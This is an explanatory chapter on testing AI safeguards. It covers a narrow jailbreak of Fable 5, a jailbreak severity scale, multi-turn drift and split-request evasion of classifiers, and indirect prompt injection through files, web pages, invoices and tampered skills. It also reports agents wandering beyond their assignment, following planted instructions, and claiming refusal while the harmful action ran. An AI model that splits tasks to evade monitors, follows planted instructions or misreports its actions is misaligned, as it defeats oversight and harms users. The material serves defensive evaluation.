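Even a clean result on universal jailbreaks leaves room for narrow ones, which unlock one specific behaviour. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Amazon reported such a bypass to the US government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own accounts give this sequence:

- On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.
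- On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.
- At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. It couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.
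- On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic argued that it was simple, yielded only what other models could already provide, and revealed no flaw in the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

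People on the government's side, mostly unnamed, saw a threat to national security. One official said other models posed no such threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The White House AI adviser David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

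The tests on weaker models support Anthropic's account of what the bypass yielded, but Anthropic ran those tests and chose the outside expert. The official's remark about Mythos suggests that the government was instead worried about how much a more successful attacker could get from a model this strong. A narrow bypass is little evidence of that, so each side could be right about its own question.

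As Tom's Hardware points out, the classifier that Anthropic trained in response doesn't change what Fable 5 can do, so the model can still find the vulnerabilities if a request gets through. The block rate of over 99% is for an attack that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. It doesn't show how well the classifier would stop the next technique, or even a thorough rewording of this one. An operator making a similar repair should keep some variants of the attack out of the training data and test on those. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic published no figures from those tests.

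Anthropic has not said how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, but BridgeMind's small test after the relaunch suggests that the increase was large for some users. If the bypass really gave attackers nothing new, those users were inconvenienced for very little extra safety, though the repair helped get the model back into service.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

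A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other models. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
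- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

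On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The government might not have accepted that result. The scale measures what an attacker gains over existing tools, which was Anthropic's argument in June, and does not separately weigh the strength of the model behind the safeguard. Scoring stops at zero gain, so a broad technique could also get the lowest rating if its discoverers had tried it only on easy targets. Reviewers would need to try it on harder targets before accepting a zero. The rating also goes out of date as other models improve, which Anthropic's Log4Shell example illustrates.

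The same four questions are useful for much smaller systems. A customer who tricks the billing assistant into writing a poem gains nothing she couldn't get from a free chatbot, so the company shouldn't block real billing questions to prevent it. A wording that reliably produces tax advice in the company's name is more useful to her, and if she posts it online, every other customer can use it the same day.

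## Testing over long conversations and many steps

Most of the tests described so far send one message and record one verdict. But a customer may get tax advice from the billing assistant without clever wording by asking for it in pieces. Similarly, an agent may take a hundred steps on a single task, and a classifier that reads each step alone can allow all of them even when the operator has barred the task as a whole.

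### Why every step can pass

An agent can end up on a barred task in several ways:

- In drift, the conversation moves gradually from a permitted subject to a barred one. A customer asks why her invoice includes sales tax, then what the rate is, then whether businesses can reclaim it, and finally, "Could mine?"
- In a split request, the user divides a barred task into parts that each look acceptable. A customer asks for a list of the year's invoices, then for a mark beside everything she bought for her office, then for the total of the marked items. Every part is about billing, but together they make up most of an expense schedule for a tax return.
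- An agent can also wander from its assignment without any push from the user. Asked to find a duplicate charge, the billing assistant notices that the customer's records are untidy and spends twenty steps merging them.

A classifier that reads one message at a time may still catch a conversation that drifts into a barred subject if the last question names that subject, but it would need the earlier turns to understand a question like "Could mine?" When a request is split across several messages, no single message reveals the task. When an agent strays into a barred subject while working, the user's messages are all innocent and the evidence is in the tool calls.

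*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this kind of failure precisely. Let g be a risk score computed from one turn alone, with threshold τ, and let G be a score that also uses the earlier turns, with threshold θ. The failure occurs when the whole conversation breaks the policy, g stays below τ on every turn, and G reaches θ at some point. Lowering τ does little good, because the same steps also occur in harmless tasks. Defenders usually benefit when an attack needs several separate successes, but not here, because the classifier judges each part correctly.

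A limit on a whole field, such as biology, is harder to avoid by splitting a task into steps than a limit on one kind of task, but it can still miss steps that belong to other fields, such as statistics or purchasing.

Minor departures from instructions seem fairly common among agents. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's work on 50,319 internal coding tasks and labelled the results. It flagged minor problems, including ignored instructions, in 14.8% of tasks, and more serious behaviour only 42 times (0.083%). Not all of these flags concern wandering, but a monitor that stopped an agent at every small departure would interrupt a lot of work.

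### What one accepted question changes

A model's earlier mistakes can also make it less likely to enforce its limits. Lei and colleagues tested this on one of their assistants, which answers staff questions for a human resources department. They gave each model a disguised out-of-scope question that it had accepted before, then asked another out-of-scope question, either plain or disguised. They compared the refusal rate for this second question with the rate for the same kind of question asked on its own.

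| Model | Plain questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 2.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6% → 58.7% | 66.7% → 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.7% → 99.1% | 74.2% → 23.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% → 99.3% | 92.9% → 29.2% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% → 80.6% | 94.9% → 69.5% |

Every model became much worse at refusing disguised questions. Gemma and Mistral still refused almost all the plain ones, so a two-turn test that used only plain questions would have missed the problem in both.

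The attacker first has to find a question that works. If attempts were independent, this would take about three tries with Llama and about twenty with Qwen at the starting rates. After that, Llama would accept nearly every disguised question, while Qwen would still refuse more than two thirds of them.

Llama refused 68.9% of disguised questions in the role of this assistant but only 4.2% across all 21 roles, so its refusal rate had little room to fall in most of the others. The size of the drop could therefore be quite different in another role.

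Ordinary conversation may also weaken refusals. In an appendix, Lei and colleagues put several in-scope questions to a banking assistant before an out-of-scope one. In one set of results, between 3% and 6% of Gemma's and Mistral's verdicts changed, while Qwen kept refusing about 99% of the questions. The appendix's text and its graph caption disagree about whether these questions were plain or disguised. In a second set, which used disguised questions, attacks succeeded more often after more in-scope questions. The success rate rose fastest for Gemma and hardly changed for Qwen.

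The changes in the first set are much smaller than most of the falls in the table. This suggests that accepting a barred request does more damage than just having a conversation. The comparison is rough, though, because the two experiments used different assistants.

These models enforced their own limits. A separate classifier that reads one message at a time can't be influenced by earlier turns, but it can't detect drift across them either. A classifier that reads the history, such as NVIDIA's topic control model, might be influenced in the same way, so an operator should run the two-turn test on it too. The operator could also test whether deleting an out-of-scope exchange from the main model's history restores its refusals, though the monitor should keep its own copy of the exchange.

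### Ways to judge the whole task

The simplest remedy is for the classifier to reread the entire conversation at every turn. It classifies all the messages so far as one text, without using its previous verdict. General guard models such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard can work this way.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, have the main model do the rereading itself. Before each reply, it works through four steps:

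1. It lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, from a set of 11 that includes gradual escalation and splitting a task.
2. It makes the best case that the user's intent is benign and the best case that it is hostile, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully at 1 or 2, answers within limits at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

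Considering both explanations is meant to stop the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive subject comes up. The training data also included harmless conversations that gradually led to a sensitive but acceptable question, so that the model wouldn't treat every escalation as an attack.

A running risk score keeps a few numbers about the conversation and updates them after each turn. The basic version from Mishra and colleagues combines three measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

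score = 0.35 × D + 0.45 × I + 0.20 × C

D measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request. It is half of one minus the cosine between the embeddings of that request and of a summary of the conversation so far. I measures how much the model has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight on sensitive details. C rises when refusals have become rarer over the last six turns. The suggested threshold for a warning is 0.45.

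These weights are better suited to detecting leaks of private information than to enforcing a topic limit. If a conversation moves to an unrelated subject, with a cosine of 0, D is 0.5 and adds only 0.175 to the score. Mishra and colleagues recommend a heavier weight on drift for services that must stay within a scope, such as educational ones. An operator with an allow-list should probably also measure distance from the permitted subject rather than from the user's first message, since that message may itself be off topic.

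The more advanced version replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network of about 52,000 parameters. For each turn, the network takes the three measures and five other numbers, such as the length of the response, as input. It also keeps a summary of earlier turns in its internal state. It can learn, for example, to give slight drift more weight when disclosures are also rising.

A sequential monitor also looks at the history, but judges the agent's steps so far as one task. It compares their combined effect with what the user asked for and what the operator permits. After the third step of the expense example, it could recognise a tax schedule even though none of the messages mentioned tax. Because it runs again as new steps arrive, it can stop a task before the last part is complete. It is also the best of these methods for detecting wandering, since it can compare the agent's actions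 with the original assignment.

OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour in Astra works broadly like this, but it may not flag a split request, because the user asked for each part. To catch one, the monitor also needs the operator's definition of what is barred.

### How well the remedies work

Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their method and attacked it with seven automated methods that spread a harmful request over several turns. Two of the seven were not used in training. The attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the best rival defence. In tests of needless refusal, the model complied with 93.3% of requests. The attacks used harmful requests rather than off-topic ones, so a model trained this way to enforce a topic limit might do better or worse.

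Mishra and colleagues compared rereading with a running score on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless chats, all with three user turns. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless chat, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, the small neural network 0.919 and Qwen3Guard 0.997.

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard both read the whole conversation, and the network scored between them. The choice of model evidently mattered at least as much as whether a system reread the conversation or kept a running score. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so a system could have earned part of its score by recognising which collection a conversation came from.

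A good separation score doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Mishra and colleagues set the network's threshold on machine-written conversations. At that threshold, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have required flagging 16.2% of the harmless chats. At that setting, if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the network would raise about 180 false alarms for every attack it caught.

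Some of the study's other figures conflict. Qwen3Guard supposedly flags every harmless chat when it is set to catch 90% of attacks, but a system with those rates could score no higher than 0.90. The recommended setting for one version of the network has a similar problem. Raising its threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 supposedly increases the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100%, although a higher threshold can't catch more on the same test. The same change supposedly reduces false alarms on ordinary chats from 100% to zero, so even if the figures are right, the setting leaves almost no room for error.

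Mishra and colleagues trained the network on four of five kinds of attack and tested it on the one left out. It did worst on split requests, with a separation score of 0.339, which means it usually rated the attack as less risky than the harmless conversation. Operators therefore can't assume that a monitor trained on drift will also catch split requests.

Evidence suggests that monitors need to see an agent's actions. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Sol could sabotage software work without a monitor noticing. Monitors that saw the model's actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. The model almost never escaped detection when a monitor built for that setting had the full record and a threshold chosen for high recall. This result is encouraging for the sequential approach, but such a monitor may raise many false alarms in other settings.

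### The costs of remembering

Rereading takes more compute as a task grows. If an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a classifier that reads each step once processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads everything after every step processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens, about 50 times as many. Rereading only after every tenth step reduces the total to 550,000, but up to nine steps can then pass between checks. A sensible compromise is to reread at intervals and before any action that is hard to reverse.

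Software can avoid some of this work by storing its earlier calculations. Activation classifiers can reuse the main model's processing of the history. They still need training on long conversations, because a classifier trained on single exchanges may not recognise a request split across several messages.

A running score isn't always faster. The measures used by Mishra and colleagues took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, 407 at 32 turns and 1,743 at 128, because their software recomputed them over the whole history. Nearly all the delay came from preparing these inputs for the neural network, which itself took only 0.2 milliseconds for a whole eight-turn conversation and 2.1 for one of 128 turns. By comparison, Llama Guard 3 read a complete eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds.

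Harmless conversation history can cause false alarms. The disclosure measure counted names of people and places, so conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing scored as riskier than attempts to build a profile of an invented private person. On those conversations, the basic score's separation was 0.159, far worse than chance. A classifier that rereads the history at every step may also repeat its false alarms. If it wrongly flags an invoice at step 5, it may keep flagging the same invoice at every later step.

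Giving older evidence less weight reduces these false alarms, but it also helps a patient attacker. If each step reduces the weight of earlier evidence by 10%, a suspicious request keeps only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of its weight after 20 ordinary steps, which an agent can easily take during a normal task.

Summaries save space but can omit important details. "The customer asked for a list of invoices and some totals" is an accurate summary of the expense example, but it leaves out the marks for office purchases. Mishra and colleagues suggest handling long agent sessions by keeping the riskiest and most recently mentioned items and grouping low-sensitivity ones, such as file paths and web addresses. Each part of a split request looks low-risk, so such a rule could discard the details a monitor needs to detect the whole request. The monitor should at least keep the original assignment and a complete list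 of tool calls with their arguments, which is usually much shorter than the tool results.

### Building a test from whole tasks

Each item in a test of this kind has to be a complete task, and the harmless tasks need to resemble the barred ones. Mishra and colleagues found that in one existing collection, every attack had three user turns and every harmless example had one, so a program that only counted turns would have got a perfect score. Their own test pairs each attack with a harmless example that has the same number of turns and a similar subject.

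The billing assistant's operator could build a small version as follows:

1. Write 50 barred tasks as drift and 50 as split requests, and give each one a harmless twin. The twin of the expense example could be a customer who wants the same list to check which office an invoice was sent to.
2. Have people confirm that every message in the split requests is acceptable alone and that the complete task is not. Otherwise the test may only measure how well the classifier reads single messages.
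3. Reword the tasks, and insert ordinary work between the important steps in some of them. Rewording reduced the separation score of one version of the neural network from 0.993 to 0.829.
4. Keep one way of splitting tasks out of the training data and use it only for testing.
5. Record the step at which the monitor raises a flag and what the agent has done by then. A flag on the last step may help with a review of the account, but it won't stop the task.
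6. Add long harmless tasks from real use and count how many the monitor interrupts.

Wandering from the assignment needs a separate test, because it doesn't start with a barred request that testers could write. The operator can give the agent ordinary assignments in an environment full of distractions, such as untidy records or an unrelated support ticket, and compare its actions with the assignment. People should label which detours the job required, since an agent looking for a duplicate charge may have to open several invoices.

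Machine-written conversations are useful for building such tests, but the tests should also include some written by people. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the machine-written conversations that Mishra and colleagues used and 0.695 on the human-written ones.

### Tasks spread over sessions and accounts

A monitor that tracks a whole conversation still loses that context when the user opens a new one. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes the possibility that a user combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful piece of work. The company therefore assesses cybersecurity risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns.

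For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' use of context from other conversations and gave its monitors more context for high-risk users. The second change makes sense for accounts that have already attracted attention, but someone who splits a task carefully may never trigger a flag, and so may never get the extra monitoring.

Another OpenAI safeguard, safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations. The company tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence where the user's intent usually isn't clear from any single message. A request split into parts is harder for such a system to detect if none of the parts produces a warning sign.

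To find split requests, a company has to keep some record of what users asked. A list of past verdicts takes little space and protects privacy better than full conversations, but it wouldn't reveal a successful split request, because the classifier would have marked every part "permitted". The company would need the text itself or a description detailed enough to show how the parts fit together.

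It also has to keep that record for long enough. Anthropic's default retention period for its Mythos models is 30 days. In its 2025 threat model, OpenAI expected serious biological misuse to take weeks or months, so a 30-day record might never contain all of a three-month project. Longer retention exposes more harmless users if the data leaks, and some customers will not accept any retention. OpenAI says its Astra monitor respects its Zero Data Retention commitments, and that this is one reason it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

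Linking accounts can also cause errors. Colleagues may share a network and a payment card, so a system that links accounts too readily could combine their unrelated work into a suspicious pattern. If it links accounts too cautiously, it will miss a person who uses several. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had measures against such users, but it gave no detection rate. If someone splits a task between models from different companies, no single company's records will contain the whole task.

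### OpenAI's case that gradual leakage was a low risk

When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI considered whether users could ask for increasingly detailed biological information, or combine harmless pieces from several sessions into something dangerous. It judged this risk low and cited a test in which the agent did not significantly help novices.

The novices were contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. After at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, each took two 60-minute quizzes about producing a biological agent, one on abrin (a plant toxin) and the other on anthrax. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz and only search engines and other ordinary resources for the other.

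| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. A smaller effect is still possible. Treating the two groups as independent gives a difference of 5.8 percentage points on the abrin quiz, give or take about 9, which is compatible with both no benefit and a gain of nearly 15 points. The anthrax result is compatible with a gain of about 11 points.

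More importantly, the test barely addresses gradual leakage. In an hour-long quiz, a participant has little time to build up information and cannot return in a new session the next week. Yet in its own threat model, OpenAI expected an attacker to keep probing for weeks or months, and listed the use of multiple accounts among the possible weaknesses. The threat model included experts as well as novices, and an expert would be better at dividing a task and putting the answers together.

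The conclusion could still be right. A novice may not know how to divide a dangerous project into harmless questions, and a topic classifier for all of biology would send many of those questions to the second model for review. But another AI model might help the novice divide the project, and the second model would have to recognise the danger in answers that look harmless individually.

A more relevant test would run for several weeks, let participants use separate sessions and accounts, and grade what they had assembled by the end. It would include some participants with expertise and keep account reviews on, since OpenAI relies on bans as well as blocks. For Astra, OpenAI argues that a biological attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help, which gives refusals, blocks and bans many chances to interfere. That argument is reasonable if some of the requests look dangerous, but an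 attacker who split the request entirely into permitted questions would trigger none of these safeguards.

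## Testing requests that arrive indirectly

A customer who wants tax advice from a billing assistant can put the request in a file and tell the assistant to follow the instructions in it, so her message never mentions tax. She may be trying to get past the limit, or she may just be saving herself some typing. An agent can also pick up instructions that a stranger planted in an invoice or on a web page, in which case the user is the victim.

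### Requests that point to their subject

"Do what the attached file says" doesn't state a subject, so a classifier that reads only this message has to guess. A deny-list lets the message through because it mentions nothing barred, and lets through every barred request that arrives the same way. A strict allow-list for billing rejects the message because it isn't recognisably about billing, even when the customer has attached an ordinary payment query.

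The obvious remedy is to show the classifier whatever the message points to, as Anthropic does with files and connected services. What that takes depends on the material:

- File: the classifier needs all the text that the agent will read. If it gets only the opening pages of a long document, its verdict covers only those pages.
- Link: a web address says little about the page behind it, and the page may change. The classifier should check the copy that the agent actually reads.
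- Image: a text classifier can't read one, so the system has to convert the image to text or use a classifier that accepts images. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on barred requests that combine text and images, but those tests score the model's response and not a classifier's verdict.
- Code: names and comments may not match what a program does, and its subject may become clear only from its output.

Once the classifier can see the file, it may mistake the file's topic for the topic of the request. "Add up the charges on this invoice" is about billing even if the invoice lists only laboratory supplies, so a label based on the file alone would be wrong. With "Do what this file says", however, the file contains the actual request. The classifier therefore has to label the task that the message and the file describe together.

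### Building paired tests

To measure the effect of pointing, an operator can give the system the same request twice, once stated and once pointed to.

1. Collect direct requests from both sides of the boundary, such as "Which of these purchases can I deduct?" and "Which of these purchases did you charge twice?"
2. Move each request, word for word, into a file, a web page, an image or a piece of code. In the conversation, replace it with a neutral message that is the same for barred and permitted requests, so that the message can't give the answer away.
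3. Add cases in which the file mentions a barred subject but the user wants a permitted job done, like adding up the laboratory invoice.
4. Run the whole agent. Record whether the text reached the classifier, what the verdict was and what the agent then did.
5. Compare the two verdicts within each pair.

Suppose 100 barred requests give these results:

| | Caught when pointed to | Missed when pointed to | Total |
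|---|---|---|---|
| Caught when stated | 68 | 27 | 95 |
| Missed when stated | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Recall falls from 95% to 70% when requests point to a file. The verdicts differ in 29 pairs, which would split roughly evenly if pointing to a file made no difference. The actual split of 27 to 2 is far beyond chance. The operator should then check how many of the 27 files reached the classifier. If 20 never did, the software that routes the text caused those misses and retraining the classifier would not fix them, while the other seven are classification errors.

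### What retrieved documents do to a verdict

Guard models fairly often misjudge a request when they have to read other material along with it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b prompted to act as guards. For each of 6,795 harmful queries, a search tool found five Wikipedia passages, much as many assistants look up documents before answering. Each guard judged the query with and without the passages. An encyclopedia entry doesn't make a harmful request any safer, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

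| What the guard checked | Verdicts that changed, average | Range across the five guards | Changes that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's query | 10.9% | 3% to 24% | 72% |
| The model's response | 8.4% | 5% to 15% | 64% (of 150 changes checked by hand) |

Llama Guard 4 was the least steady on queries: 24% of its verdicts changed, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. But gpt-oss-20b, the second steadiest on queries, was the least steady on responses. An operator who plans to use a guard on both queries and responses therefore has to test it on each.

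When gpt-oss-20b was used to check responses, it changed 12.4% of its verdicts when given one retrieved passage and 15.5% when given eight, so most of the damage came with the first. The paper concludes that even one harmless, irrelevant document makes a guard markedly worse. Its main experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because they used single passages that the search tool had chosen as relevant and random passages only in groups of five. The random passages still changed many verdicts. They did less damage than relevant ones in most comparisons, but they made Llama Guard 4's verdicts on queries even less stable. A single irrelevant document probably changes some verdicts too, but it is unclear how many.

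The documents mostly shifted verdicts towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless queries, many of which sounded dangerous, about 14% of the query verdicts changed. Two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm, and the rest were new false alarms. To explain the shift towards "safe", she and her colleagues suggest that guards may associate plain informational text with safe content.

Neither remedy tested helped much. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes on queries for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

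A topic classifier might have a worse problem than these guards, which judge harm, because a document's subject can outweigh the subject of the request. Several pages of invoices could make a tax question look like billing, and a page on sales tax could make a billing question look like tax. One precaution is to classify the request both with and without the document and look more closely when the results differ. Outside content can also halt an agent by triggering a false alarm in a guard or, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target*, by stalling the guard before it reaches a verdict.

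### Direct and indirect requests in LITMUS

The main model's own refusals also depend on how a request arrives. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a paired test built from 117 harmful requests, such as to leak data or tamper with settings, given to an agent that controls a real computer. The agent received each request directly, then again inside a local file or on a web page. In another variant, the request was still direct, but someone had tampered with a "skill", a file of working instructions that the agent loads.

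Six models given direct requests on OpenClaw, a platform for running such agents, carried out between 40.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 71.5% (DeepSeek-v3.2) of the harmful operations. Zhang and colleagues ran the indirect versions on these two models and found that both were more vulnerable to instructions that appeared in their context than to direct ones. They repeated the work on a second platform, Hermes Agent, where the pattern was less consistent.

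| How the request reached the agent (Hermes) | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 75.5% | 46.7% |
| In a local file | 80.3% | 36.5% |
| On a web page | 83.2% | 30.8% |
| Stated directly, with a tampered skill | 82.1% and 83.5% | 64.1% and 64.7% |

(The last row has two figures because the researchers tried two versions of the skill.)

The firmest finding is that tampered skills made both models less safe on both platforms. Files and web pages made Sonnet slightly less safe on OpenClaw but considerably safer on Hermes, perhaps because the two platforms present outside text to the model differently. DeepSeek's highest rate on Hermes, 84.1%, came from a direct request with a false claim that the work was authorised. Sonnet carried out fewer than 2% of requests with such claims. Indirect requests are therefore often more dangerous, but an operator can't assume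 this for a particular model and platform.

The benchmark did not include a topic classifier. The paper argues that a request hidden in a file leaves safety classifiers no signal. That is true of a classifier that reads only the user's message, but one that also reads the file receives the whole request. Many of the benchmark's operations would still pass a topic classifier, because an agent that maintains a company's computers must be allowed to change settings, and a harmful change is on the same topic as a useful one.

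LITMUS also shows why a test should record what the agent does as well as what it says. Its software inspected the computer after every conversation and then restored it, so that one test couldn't affect the next. In 2.9% to 4.8% of the direct tests on OpenClaw, depending on the model, the agent refused in words even though the harmful operation had gone through. A test that checked only the replies would have counted these cases as successes for the defence.

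### Planted instructions on the permitted subject

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. The attacker doesn't need an account with the operator and may never message the agent directly. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) states that such an attack may not require the user to type anything.

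Suppose an invoice in the billing assistant's files contains a line telling the assistant to send the refund to a different account. The topic classifier correctly labels the invoice as billing and lets it through. The instruction is illegitimate because of who wrote it, which the classifier can't determine from the topic. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the line is as much about billing as any real refund request, and a classifier strict enough to block it would block those requests too.

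The security vendor Reco reports a similar failure in its own test of Anthropic's Fable as a sales agent. The agent was told to treat the contents of customer records as data and never to follow instructions in them. One record contained a planted instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the agent ran the search. Both the user's task and the planted one concerned sales records, so a limit that kept the agent to sales would not have blocked the search.

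An allow-list still offers some protection. If the invoice contains instructions for the billing assistant to write an essay on vaccines, a classifier that reads tool results or the agent's output can stop it. A stranger can then misuse the agent only for tasks within its job, but if the agent can issue refunds, most of the possible financial loss comes from those tasks.

A deny-list usually offers less protection. For Astra, the security company Gray Swan tested planted instructions aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. Of these, only system compromise comes close to a subject that AI companies commonly bar. A biology classifier, for example, is not designed to detect an email that forwards a customer's records to a stranger.

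A topic limit with a fallback could make matters worse if a false alarm passes the task to a weaker model, which may be easier to mislead. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the fallback model. This doesn't show how much the fallback raised the overall risk, but it is a good reason to test the fallback model as carefully as the main one.

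### How well current models resist

Since a topic limit lets on-subject instructions through, much depends on whether the main model follows them. Models have quickly become better at resisting them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public contest in which, according to its organiser Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

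OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. In September, OpenAI reported that resistance to the hidden attacks had risen to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about a factor of 18.

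The table shows these results alongside figures from attacks collected by Gray Swan and from Anthropic's browser tests. The Claude figures come from The Decoder.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's hidden attacks, average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's hidden attacks, average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
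| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, model alone | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, with added defences | 0% |

The added defences scan incoming material for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions, so the result of zero successful attacks applies to the whole system, not the model alone. With 129 scenarios tested, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Claude and GPT results on Gray Swan's attacks may come from different selections of attacks, so they are only a rough guide to which company is ahead.

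Anthropic's later models seem at least as resistant. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of planted instructions. The Opus 5.5 system card reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every such test it includes.

### What the averages leave out

Like SecureBio's overall scores, an average of 99.79% can hide a weak spot. An agent could reach that average by being perfectly safe in 99 of 100 scenarios and failing 21% of the time in the last, perhaps a redirected refund. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the hidden attacks on average, but in OpenAI's browsing test, where a simulated message board was full of improper instructions, it followed them 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke such behaviour, as a determined attacker would. Astra followed none of the instructions.

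The kind of interface also matters. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a failure rate of 0% in a coding test. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, ten would have been enough to pass 78.6%. Evidently, attacks succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others, so neither 17.8% nor 78.6% describes a typical scenario.

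Results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. Astra's 99.79% against so strong an attacker is impressive, but OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the score partly measures resistance to a familiar kind of attack. Gray Swan's attacks are a more independent check, although they are a fixed collection.

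A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm to expect. If a widely used assistant encountered 10,000 planted instructions a month, a 0.21% failure rate would mean about 21 successful attacks, and the rate counts an attack that reveals a customer's name the same as one that empties an account.

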